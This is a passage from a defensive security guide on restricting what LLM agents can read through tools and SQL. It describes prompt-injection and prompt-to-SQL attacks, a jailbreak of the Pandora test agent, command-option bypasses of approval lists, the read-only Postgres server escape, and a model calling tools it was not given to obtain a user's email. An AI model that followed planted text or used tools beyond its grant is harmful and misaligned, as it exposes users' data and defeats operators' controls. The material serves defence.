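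Quarkslab gives two versions of its fix. One removes the patient number from the tool's arguments, as above. The other keeps the number, compares it with the one in the session and refuses the request if they differ. Removing the argument is safer because developers can't forget a check they don't need to write, but the comparison helps with monitoring because a mismatch may mean somebody is attacking the agent, and the software can log it.

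A support worker serves many customers, so the customer number can't come from the worker's login. The application can instead take the number from the case the worker has open and reject any other. An agent that sorts tickets overnight has no logged-in user, so its developer has to give it its own account with narrow access.

### Four ways to enforce the limit

Developers can enforce a user's access limits in the agent's own tools, in the service behind them or in the database, or they can issue a permission that covers only one task. The table shows how many order rows the agent can reach during a pharmacy customer's conversation under each design, both when it works and after a typical mistake. With a shared account and no checks, the agent can reach 50,000 rows.

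| Design | Rows if it works | Rows after a mistake | The mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account, checks in application code | 40 | 50,000 | One tool lacks the check |
| Token delegated from the user | 40 | 50,000 | The order service checks the token, then returns any order requested |
| Row-level security | 40 | 50,000 | The agent's account is exempt from the rule |
| Permission for a single task | 1 | 40 | The model decides which of the customer's orders it covers |

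Checks in application code, such as the one in the corrected order lookup above, take the least work to add because the database and the login system stay as they are. But every tool needs the check, and a developer who adds a tool later may leave it out. The design also suits only tools with fixed queries, because the developer has no reliable place to insert the customer number if the model writes its own SQL.

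A delegated token moves the check into the service behind the tool. The token is a signed pass that identifies a user, the service it is for and the kinds of action it allows. The agent's software exchanges the customer's login for a token addressed to the order service, which then looks up only that customer's orders. Microsoft recommends this arrangement because it limits the damage even if the model still controls the user number. However, every service has to accept such tokens and apply its own rules to them. Tokens also expire, which can interrupt a long task, and anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. In an example from the documentation of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to models and tools, the token lasts an hour.

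Row-level security puts the check in the database. The application gives the database the customer's identity at the start of each request, and a rule limits every query to that customer's rows. A query for the whole order table then returns only that customer's 40 rows. Row-level security is therefore the best of the four for agents that write their own SQL, but the developer has to write and test a rule for every table, and complicated rules can slow queries down.

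According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, Oracle's database checks each query against the end user's roles and attributes, and the application's own account needs only basic privileges. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes how identity details from a user's token reach the database session, where row filters and the audit log can use them. An investigator could then see which user each query served.

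Row-level security can fail without any visible error. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, administrator accounts bypass the rules, as does the table owner's account by default. An operator who followed the setup instructions that ask for administrator access would switch the protection off. The protection also fails if the customer's identity is kept in a setting that the agent's SQL can change. Applications also reuse database connections to save time, and a connection that keeps the last customer's identity will show that customer's 40 rows to the next customer. Developers can prevent this by setting the identity anew for each transaction, so that it expires when the transaction ends.

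Oracle's *Deep Data Security* claims that its rules hold "even if the application or agentic AI layer gets subverted". That is plausible when the model is misled. It is harder to accept when the application is subverted, in any design where the application identifies the user to the database, because an attacker who controlled the application could name any user.

The first three designs can't limit the agent to fewer than 40 rows, but a permission for a single task can. Suppose the pharmacy customer starts the chat from the page for one order. The application gives the agent a permission for that order alone, similar to Hardy's capability, and cancels it when the chat ends.

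Narrow permissions are less convenient, since a customer who asks about three parcels has to select all three, and a question about the year's spending still needs access to all 40 rows. The permission also has to come from something the customer did, such as opening a page, because if the model chooses the orders, planted text can influence its choice. A token that covers all 40 rows gives little protection even if it expires in ten minutes, because an agent can fetch them in well under a second.

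For the support agent, it is sensible to use session-bound identifiers in every tool and row-level security in the database, which still restricts access if a tool lacks a check. Single-task permissions are worth the extra work where a page or case already shows which record the user means.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules on tokens affect which of these designs developers get ready-made. MCP's *Authorization* (version of 28 July 2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers reached over the web should follow the specification if they support authorisation. Servers that run as a local program and exchange text directly with the agent should take their credentials from the environment (settings stored on the machine). These credentials can easily be a single database password shared by all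 users.

When a server does use tokens, the agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and that server must reject any token not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the user's token on to another service, for which it needs a separate token. Without these rules, an attacker could take a token meant for one service and use it at another, and the second service's logs could show the wrong party as the source of the request.

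The specification gives much less guidance on which rows a server may return. It requires servers to take "all necessary steps" to keep data from unauthorised parties, but leaves developers to work out what those steps are. The token rules would not prevent a server from checking the pharmacy customer's token correctly and then querying the database through an account that can read all 50,000 rows.

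Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against this gap. It lists treating the permissions in a token, known as scopes, as sufficient without further checks on the server as a common mistake. A scope such as "read orders" permits a kind of action but doesn't specify whose orders can be read. The guidance also applies the session rule to state handles, which are reference numbers, such as one for a shopping basket, that a server issues and later receives back as a tool argument. Anyone might guess or copy a handle, so the server should tie it to a user ID taken from the verified token.

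The specification offers little support for limiting permissions to a single task. It recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't set a lifetime. When a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the agent's software requests a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing one, so that it keeps access it may need again. Over a long conversation, the agent's permissions can grow even if each task is small. Operators who want permissions to shrink after each task have to build that themselves.

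*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article published by the Agentic AI Foundation, describes the July revision's changes as clarifications of established practice in OAuth, the standard on which MCP's tokens are based. Companies that already use OAuth can apply what they have. The revision was not intended to supply their rules about individual records, which still have to come from their own services and databases.

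### When the user is the victim

Limits based on identity do little to protect a user whose agent reads planted text, as with the outsider's support ticket. Wang and colleagues give the example of an analyst who asks an agent to reconcile quarterly figures. Someone outside the company has written a note in one table cell telling the agent to export the customer contact list as well. A delegated token correctly identifies the analyst, so if the analyst is allowed to see that list, row-level security returns every contact and the audit log records an authorised query by a member of staff.

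How much an outsider can reach depends on whose agent reads the text. The first three designs leave 40 rows exposed if it is the pharmacy customer's agent, and 50,000 if it is the agent of a support worker who may open any order, even though every identity check has worked. Agents for staff therefore need narrow permissions more than agents for customers do. Tying the worker's agent to the open case would cut the exposure to that customer's 40 rows, and tying it to the order in question would cut it to 1.

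## Checking the arguments an agent passes to retrieval tools

An order lookup that takes the customer's identity from the session still lets the model fill in every other argument. In a document search, the model might fill in the search phrase, the collection, the dates and the number of results. An attacker who steers the agent can use any of these arguments to reach data that the task doesn't need.

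Argument smuggling is a convenient label for this, and for hiding outgoing data in an argument, but it is not a settled technical term. Security teams know parts of it by older names, including SQL injection, argument injection and parameter tampering. In argument injection, a program wrongly treats a value as one of its own command options. Parameter tampering means changing a value in a web request, such as an account number, to reach something else. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* is broader and covers any use an attacker makes of an agent's tools.

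It helps to sort cases by what the argument carries, because each kind needs a different fix.

| What the argument carries | Example from the support agent | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's identifier | Another customer's number | Take identity from the session |
| Excess breadth | A request for 5,000 results | Set limits on the server |
| Query-language syntax | Part of an SQL command inside an order number | Keep values separate from commands |
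| An undeclared field or tool | A setting missing from the tool's description | Reject unknown names |
| Private data on its way out | Order details inside a web address | Control where tools can send data |

Models put private data into arguments even when nobody is attacking. *ToolMinimize* (2026) found at least one unnecessary item of personal data in 81–88% of the tool calls it tested under ordinary instructions.

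### Excess breadth

A request is over-broad if it is valid but covers more data than the task needs. The cause may be a wildcard, a huge result limit, a twenty-year date range or a blank filter, which many tools treat as "match everything". None of these is suspicious in itself, since someone preparing an annual report might need any of them.

Agents also fetch too much on their own. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools available for each. They measured the excess as

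tools called / tools needed

A customer's request for a bank balance needs one lookup. An agent that also fetches the transaction history and card details scores 3. The models' average scores ranged from 1.18 to 2.39. They scored close to 1 on precise requests but 2.7 on vague ones.

The study used a very literal reading of requests and counted extra tools, not extra rows. Still, people who reviewed 340 of the extra calls judged 71% unwanted and only 12% wanted. An operator therefore can't treat a broad request as a sign of an attack, and needs limits that apply whatever the cause.

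Writing the limit into the model's instructions is unreliable. In Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026), engineers told GPT-4o-mini to always ask a search tool for nine results, but it did so in 68.4% of 1,135 calls. They saw the same kind of problem in models up to GPT-5-mini, with no attacker involved.

A limit enforced by the server works better, provided it limits the right quantity. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) includes a log from a simulated police investigation in which the model Fable 5.1 requested records on 168 phones near a shooting. The server rejected the query because it listed more than 100 values, and the model narrowed its search to the 32 nearest phones. But an earlier query in the same log, for a 28-minute period in an area around the scene, had returned more than 7 million bytes. Capping the number of values in a query does not cap the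 amount of data returned.

### Undeclared fields and tools

Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it takes. Developers may not realize that in JSON Schema, the format the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses, an object accepts fields the schema doesn't mention unless they set `additionalProperties` to false. MCP's *Tools* (2026) recommends that setting for tools that take no arguments, but its sample tools with arguments leave it out. The specification also requires servers to validate all inputs, but a validator using one of those sample schemas would accept an extra field.

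The harm depends on the service behind the tool. Suppose the support company's search service has a setting that includes deleted documents, and the search tool copies every field it receives into its request to that service. The model can then turn the setting on by including it in the tool's arguments, even though the setting isn't in the tool's schema. Web developers call a closely related flaw mass assignment.

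A model can also call a tool that nobody gave it. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes this happening at the research company Answer.AI. Claude 4.5 called a function for adding notes that was not on its tool list, using made-up arguments, and the call added a note. In a later test, the model was given only one GitHub tool, which lists reported issues, but it called another that returns the user's profile and obtained Czapla's email address.

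These calls worked because the software ran any existing function the model named. The tool list showed the model which functions were available but didn't restrict which ones the software would run. A developer can't rule out the flaw by trying a few prompts, because the behaviour was erratic. In one test, adding an exclamation mark to the user's message turned a successful call into a refusal.

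To prevent this, the application that made the list for a conversation should compare the name in each call with that list and refuse the call if the name is missing. MCP servers return an error for unknown tools, but the profile tool is a valid tool on GitHub's server, which has no way to detect that the application meant to withhold it.

Some model providers offer a strict mode, which forces the model's output to fit the declared tools. When Czapla tried Anthropic's version, it accepted at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters. A set of 15 tools took about a minute to prepare, and responses then took twice as long. Those limits date from early 2026 and may have changed. OpenAI's models usually run in strict mode, but Czapla found that they tended to put the forbidden request inside an argument to a permitted tool. Ordinary software can check names and fields after the model has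 written the call, but each refused call adds an extra turn.

### Why approving a tool by name is not enough

Many coding agents ask the user before running a system command, unless it is on a list of commands considered safe, such as file searches. In October 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* that it had bypassed this protection in three popular agents, using a single prompt to run an attacker's code on each. The lists approved commands by name, and the attacks exploited the commands' options. Some search commands, for example, have an option that starts another program.

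One of the agents did block options known to be dangerous, but the researchers found two approved commands whose options it did not restrict. One could write a file and the other could run it. In another agent, the model could supply only a search phrase, but the tool pasted the phrase into a command without marking it as plain text, so the command treated any phrase that looked like an option as one. A standard separator before the phrase prevents this.

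Trail of Bits recommends running such agents in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the machine. A sandbox or container does little to limit a support agent's access to data, because the agent still needs its database connection.

The blocked options show the general weakness of blocklists. An attacker needs to find only one harmful value that the developer didn't foresee. Hardy rejected a list of forbidden files for a similar reason. A developer who blocks the asterisk to prevent over-broad searches must also handle blank filters and start dates in 1900.

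An allowlist rejects values that the developer didn't anticipate. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) tested an allowlist-based checker called ScopeGate with 48 altered requests, none of which got through. Some used different capitals, invisible characters or letters that look alike. Such changes can get a value past a blocklist because it no longer matches an entry, but an allowlist rejects it for the same reason.

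Even a numerical limit can act as a blocklist. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was above a ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number") never counts as greater than a ceiling, so a payment with that amount passed. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling. A limit on search results needs the same kind of check.

### Six steps for checking a call

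The software between the model and the data can check each call in this order:

1. Reject any tool or field that is not on the list for this conversation.
2. Check the type and range of every value, and accept only what the rule allows.
3. Replace free text with fixed choices wherever the developer knows the possible values.
4. Apply limits on the server, after filling in anything the request left blank.
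5. Compare the request with the task.
6. Run the call.

The fourth step has to fill in missing values before it applies limits. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) first gives a request with missing dates a definite start and end, then checks that the range doesn't exceed a maximum number of days. If the check came first, a request without dates would have no range to measure and might pass.

For the third step, Microsoft's engineers replaced the result limit with a meaningless code word, which their search service translated into a full set of search settings. The model sent the right code in all 1,135 calls. But no one tried to make it send a different one during the test, so every code that the service accepts has to be safe. Microsoft considers the code a tool for experiments and advises developers of finished products to fix such settings on the server, where the model can't change them.

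The steps are easier to follow with an example. A pharmacy customer asks the support agent when a parcel will arrive. A planted ticket has steered the agent, which writes this search:

```
search_documents(
    query           = "delivery complaints",
    collection      = "*",
    max_results     = 5000,
    start_date      = (blank),
    include_deleted = true)
```

The session supplies the tenant, so the search can reach only the pharmacy's documents, but those include thousands of tickets from other customers. After each refusal, the agent corrects the fault and tries again.

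| Check | What it finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fields | The tool does not declare `include_deleted` | The software refuses, and the agent drops the field |
| Types and ranges | The limit is 5,000, but the tool allows 1 to 10 | The software refuses, and the agent asks for 10 |
| Fixed choices | The wildcard is not one of manuals, policies or tickets | The software refuses, and the agent chooses tickets |
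| Server limits | The start date is blank | The server searches only the last 90 days |
| Task | A parcel question does not call for other customers' tickets | The software refuses, and the agent searches policies |

The agent then receives up to ten passages from the delivery policies. The server should also count the passages it has returned during the conversation. Otherwise the agent could still retrieve 5,000 passages by running 500 searches for ten each.

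A more careful attacker would have avoided the first three refusals, for example by searching for ten recent tickets about delivery complaints. That search uses only declared fields and permitted values, so only the comparison with the task would stop it.

### Valid structure is not authorisation

A schema can check whether an account number has the right format, but not whether this user may have data from that account. *LEANGUARD* (2026) sorts policy-violating tool calls into five kinds, only one of which consists of malformed calls. The others include requests that can be well formed, such as cancelling a flight that has already left or a ticket that the airline's rules make non-refundable.

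Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three common frameworks for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked by default whether the values in a particular call were authorised. In a demonstration with invented payment data, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's approved list.

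The list of approved accounts must come from a source the model can't influence. If the agent could add accounts to it after reading an email, an attacker could get an account approved just by sending an email. Developers can add these checks to all three products, so the audit shows which checks the software leaves to developers. It doesn't measure how many finished agents are vulnerable.

### Policy languages for tool calls

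To compare an agent's request with its task, a system needs a record of what the task allows. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) derives this record from the user's wording. If a user asks to see this period's records and a summary of anomalies, the agent may read and summarise records from that period. The system hides the export tool and refuses calls to it, even if the agent's account has permission to export.

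Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, developed a language for writing such limits as rules that software can enforce. In simplified form, a policy for the pharmacy customer's question might be:

```
allow search_documents
    when collection in {manuals, policies} and max_results <= 10
allow look_up_order
    when order_number == 1234
block everything else
```

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any retrieved text that an outsider could have planted. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

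A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval if it would allow anything the old policy blocked. Adding the ticket collection therefore needs approval, but lowering the limit from ten results to five does not. A logic solver compares the two policies, so an attacker who fools the model still can't widen the policy without approval. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages, only 6% of updates needed approval.

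*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) instead turns an organisation's written policy into fixed rules that apply to every task. The paper also reports a rerun of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table compares agents with and without each defence, and its last column covers runs without an attack.

| Defence and test | Source of figures | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
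| Progent, all of AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues; tasks from Yu and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, travel | Yu and colleagues | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS, office work | Yu and colleagues | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS, Slack | Yu and colleagues | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

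Progent did worse in the rerun, but the two tests used different models and the rerun covered only 16 banking tasks. Progent could plausibly reduce task completion by anywhere from 4 to 31 percentage points. Yu and colleagues were also comparing it with their own system. Still, their explanation for the attacks that got past Progent is convincing. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so a policy based on that request could not specify the right account.

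The Slack result shows that strict rules can make an agent much less useful. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on a person or web page that it finds while reading, and the rules block such targets. An operator would probably switch off a defence that let the agent finish only one task in seven.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this by letting rules refer to earlier results. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent may pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the transaction history. The researchers assumed an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any way to reach the attacker's goal. With four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of AgentDojo attacks, and the agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks.

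Protection was weaker on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks in which the attacks misuse tools the agent needs. Sapien ruled out 65% of attacks on the full set, compared with 32% for a plain list of allowed tools. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, which is a long wait for a customer in a support chat.

These results are better evidence about harmful actions, such as payments, than about over-broad reading. In their AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues allowed common read-only tools throughout. Sapien also often leaves such tools unrestricted so that the agent can explore. *CapLite* (2026) reports no policy violations in 25,452 test runs, but its exact matching of sensitive values against the user's request applies to writes and destinations such as web addresses. The developer of a document search tool therefore has to set explicit read limits and enforce them on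 the server.

### Mistakes in the rules

Software enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. When Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into rules, the policy "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that also blocked the lookups needed for authentication. Their checker had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing policies with scenarios written by someone independent, since a rule can give consistent answers and still be wrong.

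A rule can also fail to run. In early versions of the system described in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), the rule language could not express conditions on lists, and the software silently discarded about a quarter of the rules the model wrote. The finished system lets operators choose whether a broken rule allows or blocks a call. A broken rule should block the call if the tool can return other people's data.

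Developers could ask a model to judge each call instead of writing rules, but that is less dependable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, the checker gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions, but a low rating did not guarantee that it would block the action. The checker may also lack the information it needs, since a document number in a search request, for instance, doesn't show whose document it is.

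In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking the agent to justify its own calls raised the amount of unnecessary private data by 9%, apparently because the models treated a stated reason as permission. Having the model remove unjustified calls before they ran cut the amount by 36%.

Exact limits worked better. When the researchers told the models which tools a task needed, unnecessary tool use almost disappeared, and the agents still called 95% of the necessary tools. When the list included a few extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. If a developer loosens a rule to avoid blocking legitimate work, the agent will probably use the extra access even on tasks that don't need it.

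## Limiting the database queries an agent writes

The support agent's order lookup runs a fixed query, and the model fills in only an order number. In agents for analysts, the model often writes the whole SQL query and passes it to the database as a single argument. Range checks and fixed choices don't work well on such an argument, because one line of SQL can name any table and return every row in it. The developer has to limit what the query can do when it reaches the database, and what a person can work out from the answers.

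### How a question becomes a query

An agent built with a framework such as LangChain answers a question about a database through the usual agent loop. The prompt lists the table and column names, the model uses them to write an SQL query, and the software adds the result to the prompt. The model then writes an answer or another query.

An attacker can subvert this in two ways. A user can ask for data they aren't allowed to see, and the model may write the query anyway. Or someone can store text in a table so that the model reads it in a result and uses it in its next query. The text can be in an ordinary cell or, as Wang and colleagues point out, in a column comment, a note describing the column's contents.

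*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, by Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023), examined these attacks under the name prompt-to-SQL injection. The attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model translates a plain sentence into a command, as *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) notes. Parameterised queries, the usual defence against SQL injection, don't help because they protect the values in a command that a developer wrote, and here the model writes the command.

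In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a mock job site with a chatbot that could read and change every table in the database. They ran each attack 20 times against GPT-3.5. With LangChain's default instructions, the chatbot ran any query a user requested. When the researchers told the model to return only rows that belonged to the person asking, a user who claimed to be somebody else still got the other person's data in all 20 runs.

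An outsider could also attack the site by posting a job. Text in the job description made the chatbot change another user's email address to the attacker's, which would have let the attacker reset that user's password. The chatbot then ran the query the user had asked for, so the answer looked normal.

Two security analysts hired for the study attacked five open-source applications with planted text and succeeded against all five, but limits in the code blocked some attacks. One application rejected every database write, and another ran only one query per question, which prevented attacks that needed a second query. These tests used models from 2023, but Wang and colleagues report that planted SQL still gets into queries written by newer models.

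Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, demonstrated attacks on Pandora, a test agent connected to a sample database. Pandora classifies each question before turning it into SQL, and its instructions for both steps forbade access to restricted tables. When an attacker logged in as a customer and asked for employee records, Pandora refused. The attacker then supplied invented examples that linked the customer's name to the restricted tables, and the model wrote the forbidden query. The second set of instructions added little protection because, like the first, it worked only if the model followed it.

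In Park's other scenario, a customer hides instructions in a field such as delivery notes. When a customer service worker asks for that customer's purchases, the model writes and sends a phishing email to staff instead of summarising the result. The worker is entitled to see every row, so no limit on the SQL would prevent this.

### Keeping stored text away from the model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an SQL agent in which the model never sees the contents of the database. The model writes the query and the code to analyse its result, and ordinary software runs both and shows the user a table or chart. Text planted in the database can't influence the next query because no model reads it. But the agent also can't notice that a result makes no sense and try again. If the developer adds a model to judge whether the answer is good enough,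 attackers can target that model. A user can still mislead the agent through the question.

Pedro and colleagues kept the usual design and had a second model inspect each result before the main one read it. The inspector caught 99.55% of 1,120 planted texts, missing about five, and flagged none of the 150 harmless results. Each check took about 0.43 seconds. A model had generated many of the planted texts by rewording the analysts' prompts, so the test is weak evidence of how well the inspector would catch text written specifically to fool it.

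### The read-only Postgres server

If planted text may reach the model, the database has to withstand any query the model writes. Many developers try to ensure this with a read-only mode. The best-documented failure of such a mode is the flaw that TrendAI exploited in its support-desk scenario. The flaw was in a small server that Anthropic published in November 2024 as a reference example. The server let agents query PostgreSQL databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and was advertised as preventing them from changing anything.

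The promise relied on transactions. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL rejects any attempt to change stored data inside one marked read-only. For each tool call, the server did the following:

1. It opened a read-only transaction.
2. It sent the model's text to the database.
3. It rolled back the transaction, which cancels any changes, and returned the connection to a shared pool.

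The flaw was in the second step, where the server's database driver accepted several statements in one piece of text. One of those statements could close the transaction, and any statement after it ran with the full rights of the agent's account. The server's later rollback had no effect because the transaction had already closed.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) calls this a classic SQL injection, although the tool existed to run whatever SQL it received. The submitted text escaped from the read-only wrapper. When TrendAI's researchers asked the coding assistant Cursor to look for vulnerabilities in the server, it first reported that the server allowed only reads. When they asked whether it was sure, it found the bypass within seconds.

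The fix took a long time to reach users:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw privately |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog, unaware of that report, submits its own with a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Zed Industries fixes its separate version of the server |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the source code and archives the project, but the published packages stay unpatched |
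| 21 August 2025 | Datadog publishes the flaw |
| 28 January 2026 | TrendAI reports the packaged image to Docker |
| 30 January 2026 | Docker confirms the flaw and plans the image's removal, which follows |

The Docker image, which had more than 100,000 downloads, therefore remained vulnerable for 14 months after the first private report and for five months after Datadog published the flaw. Another package of the same server was still getting 21,000 downloads a week in August 2025, after Anthropic had stopped supporting it. Correcting the source code did not protect people who installed either package.

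Park describes the case as a dormant bug that became dangerous when somebody connected an agent, since no person would type such a query by accident. That description is odd for a server built for agents. It better fits older database software, where a flaw may have been harmless for years because only trusted programs could send queries.

### A role without write rights, and one statement per call

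The main fix is to give the agent its own database role, an account with a defined set of rights, and to grant that role no right to change data. PostgreSQL then rejects a write even if the submitted text has ended the read-only transaction. A developer can also make transactions read-only by default for the role, but this is only a second barrier, because a session can switch that default off, whereas it can't grant itself rights the role lacks.

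The server should also accept only one statement per call. Datadog's patch does this with a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL rejects if it contains more than one command. The submitted text can therefore no longer close the transaction and then run further commands.

Datadog's patch also discards the database connection after every call, because even with a restricted role, a user can change settings that persist for the next user of the same connection. In Datadog's example, an attacker sets the query time limit to one millisecond, and other people's queries fail until the server replaces the connection.

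Makers of other database tools have also made the mistake of relying on a check of the query's text. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, one server checked only that a query began with the keyword for reading data. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a tool in ProxySQL, which sits between applications and their databases. The tool checked the query's text against a weak list of forbidden terms, then ran it on a connection that accepted several statements at once.

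Amazon Web Services (AWS) corrected its Postgres server in September 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that an incomplete blocklist let crafted SQL change data in read-only mode. Five days later, *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that planted text could also trigger operating-system commands on some customers' own database machines, but only if the agent's role was an administrator or had the right to start programs. AWS recommends a role with minimal rights as the strongest control, with the blocklist as an additional layer.

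An allowlist can also fail if it doesn't cover the whole query. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for agents, parses each query into its grammatical parts and checks the functions it calls against a list. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the server skipped this check in the FROM clause, the part of a query that names its tables. A function placed there could read files from the database machine. VulnCheck rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Callahan (2026) writes in *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* that a researcher reported the flaw in June and that no fix had been released by 5 September.

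It is less certain how common such flaws are. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, says the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 servers. That count needs confirmation, because Vivek's company sells a competing product and the article misdates Datadog's report by eight months. The documented cases still show that a developer shouldn't rely on the server's own check.

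A rule against writes still lets an agent read files or a table of login tokens. Read-only access would have stopped the data from getting out in the Supabase attack, as Willison (2025) notes, but it doesn't stop a user from receiving data in the agent's reply. The agent's database role therefore also needs read rights limited to the tables its work requires, with no right to read files.

### Finding one person's figure from permitted totals

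Even a correctly limited role can leak data if someone combines the answers to several permitted queries. Suppose a tax office lets its analysts see totals but not any individual's tax. An analyst's agent runs two queries:

- Total tax for all regions: 4,812,000
- Total tax for all regions except North: 4,700,000

North has only one taxpayer, so that person paid

4,812,000 − 4,700,000 = 112,000

This is called differencing, and the example is from Wang and colleagues, with figures added. Neither query retrieves an individual's record, and each would pass if checked on its own. Row-level security doesn't prevent this, because the analyst's totals have to include everyone's rows.

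Averages leak in the same way. If n people have an average of m, and the average is m′ without one of them, that person's figure is

n × m − (n − 1) × m′

Comparing two lists can also reveal private information. In an example from *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of database question-answering systems, a user asks for the names of all students and then for the names of students without a disability. Anyone who appears only on the first list has a disability. The study also describes attackers who scatter such queries among harmless ones, so a reviewer is less likely to notice the pattern.

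An analyst using an ordinary query tool has to think of the subtraction, but an agent can plan it after receiving one broad goal. Suppose the analyst asks how much each region contributes to total tax, and the agent is not allowed to list regions separately. It can get the overall total, get the total again with each region left out in turn, and subtract. With six regions, this takes seven permitted queries. The resulting table gives North's contribution as 112,000, which reveals one person's tax even though the analyst may never have meant to learn it.

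Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate attack technique and describe the risk as distinctive to agents that analyse databases, though they acknowledge that the much older arithmetic behind it also threatened earlier query systems. With an agent, a user can cause a disclosure without skill or even bad intent. A check on the agent's final reply may not help, because a table of regional contributions looks harmless unless the software has data showing that North has only one taxpayer. Wang and colleagues conclude that controls have to track what a whole session discloses.

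### Comparing the controls

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation against SQL injection. These measures can stop a harmful command, but the tax example doesn't contain one. The table compares six controls, including three that limit what answers reveal about individuals.

| Control | What it stops | Does it block the tax example? | Main cost |
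|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed query templates | Queries the developer did not write | Only if no template can leave out a region | The agent cannot answer unforeseen questions |
| Restricted views | Access to hidden tables, columns and rows | Only if the view merges North with another region | Less detail, and views to maintain |
| Parsing with an allowlist | Writes, extra statements and unlisted tables or functions | No | Gaps in the parser |
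| Minimum group size | Totals that cover only a few people | No, in its simple form | No figures for small groups |
| Query budget | Long series of queries | Only if the budget is a single query | Interrupted analysis |
| Differential privacy | Reliable inference about one person | Yes, within a fixed privacy budget | Less accurate answers |

#### Templates, views and parsing

With fixed templates, the developer writes the queries, and the model only chooses one and fills in its values. Pedro and colleagues list this first among their recommendations, ahead of letting a model write SQL. In the tax office example, a template that returns only the overall total is safe, but one that accepts any choice of regions would allow both the subtraction and a direct request for North. Templates don't remove the problem of combined answers, but the developer has only a short list of queries to check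 for it.

*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a serious drawback for analysts, who mostly ask new questions. It matters much less for the support agent, because customers mostly ask about their orders.

A restricted view gives the agent more freedom. A view is a stored query that the database presents as if it were a table. The developer lets the agent's role read the view but not the tables beneath it, and the model can then write any query against the view. Microsoft (2026) offers a tool server that applies this principle by exposing only the tables, views and stored procedures (prepared database routines) that the developer lists. It can also limit the visible fields by role.

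A view that only hides taxpayers' names wouldn't stop the subtraction. The tax office could instead create a view with one total per region and merge any region with fewer than ten taxpayers into a neighbour. If North became part of "North and East", no query against the view could separate the two. The office would still have to check its other views, because one with totals by occupation and region could expose the same person.

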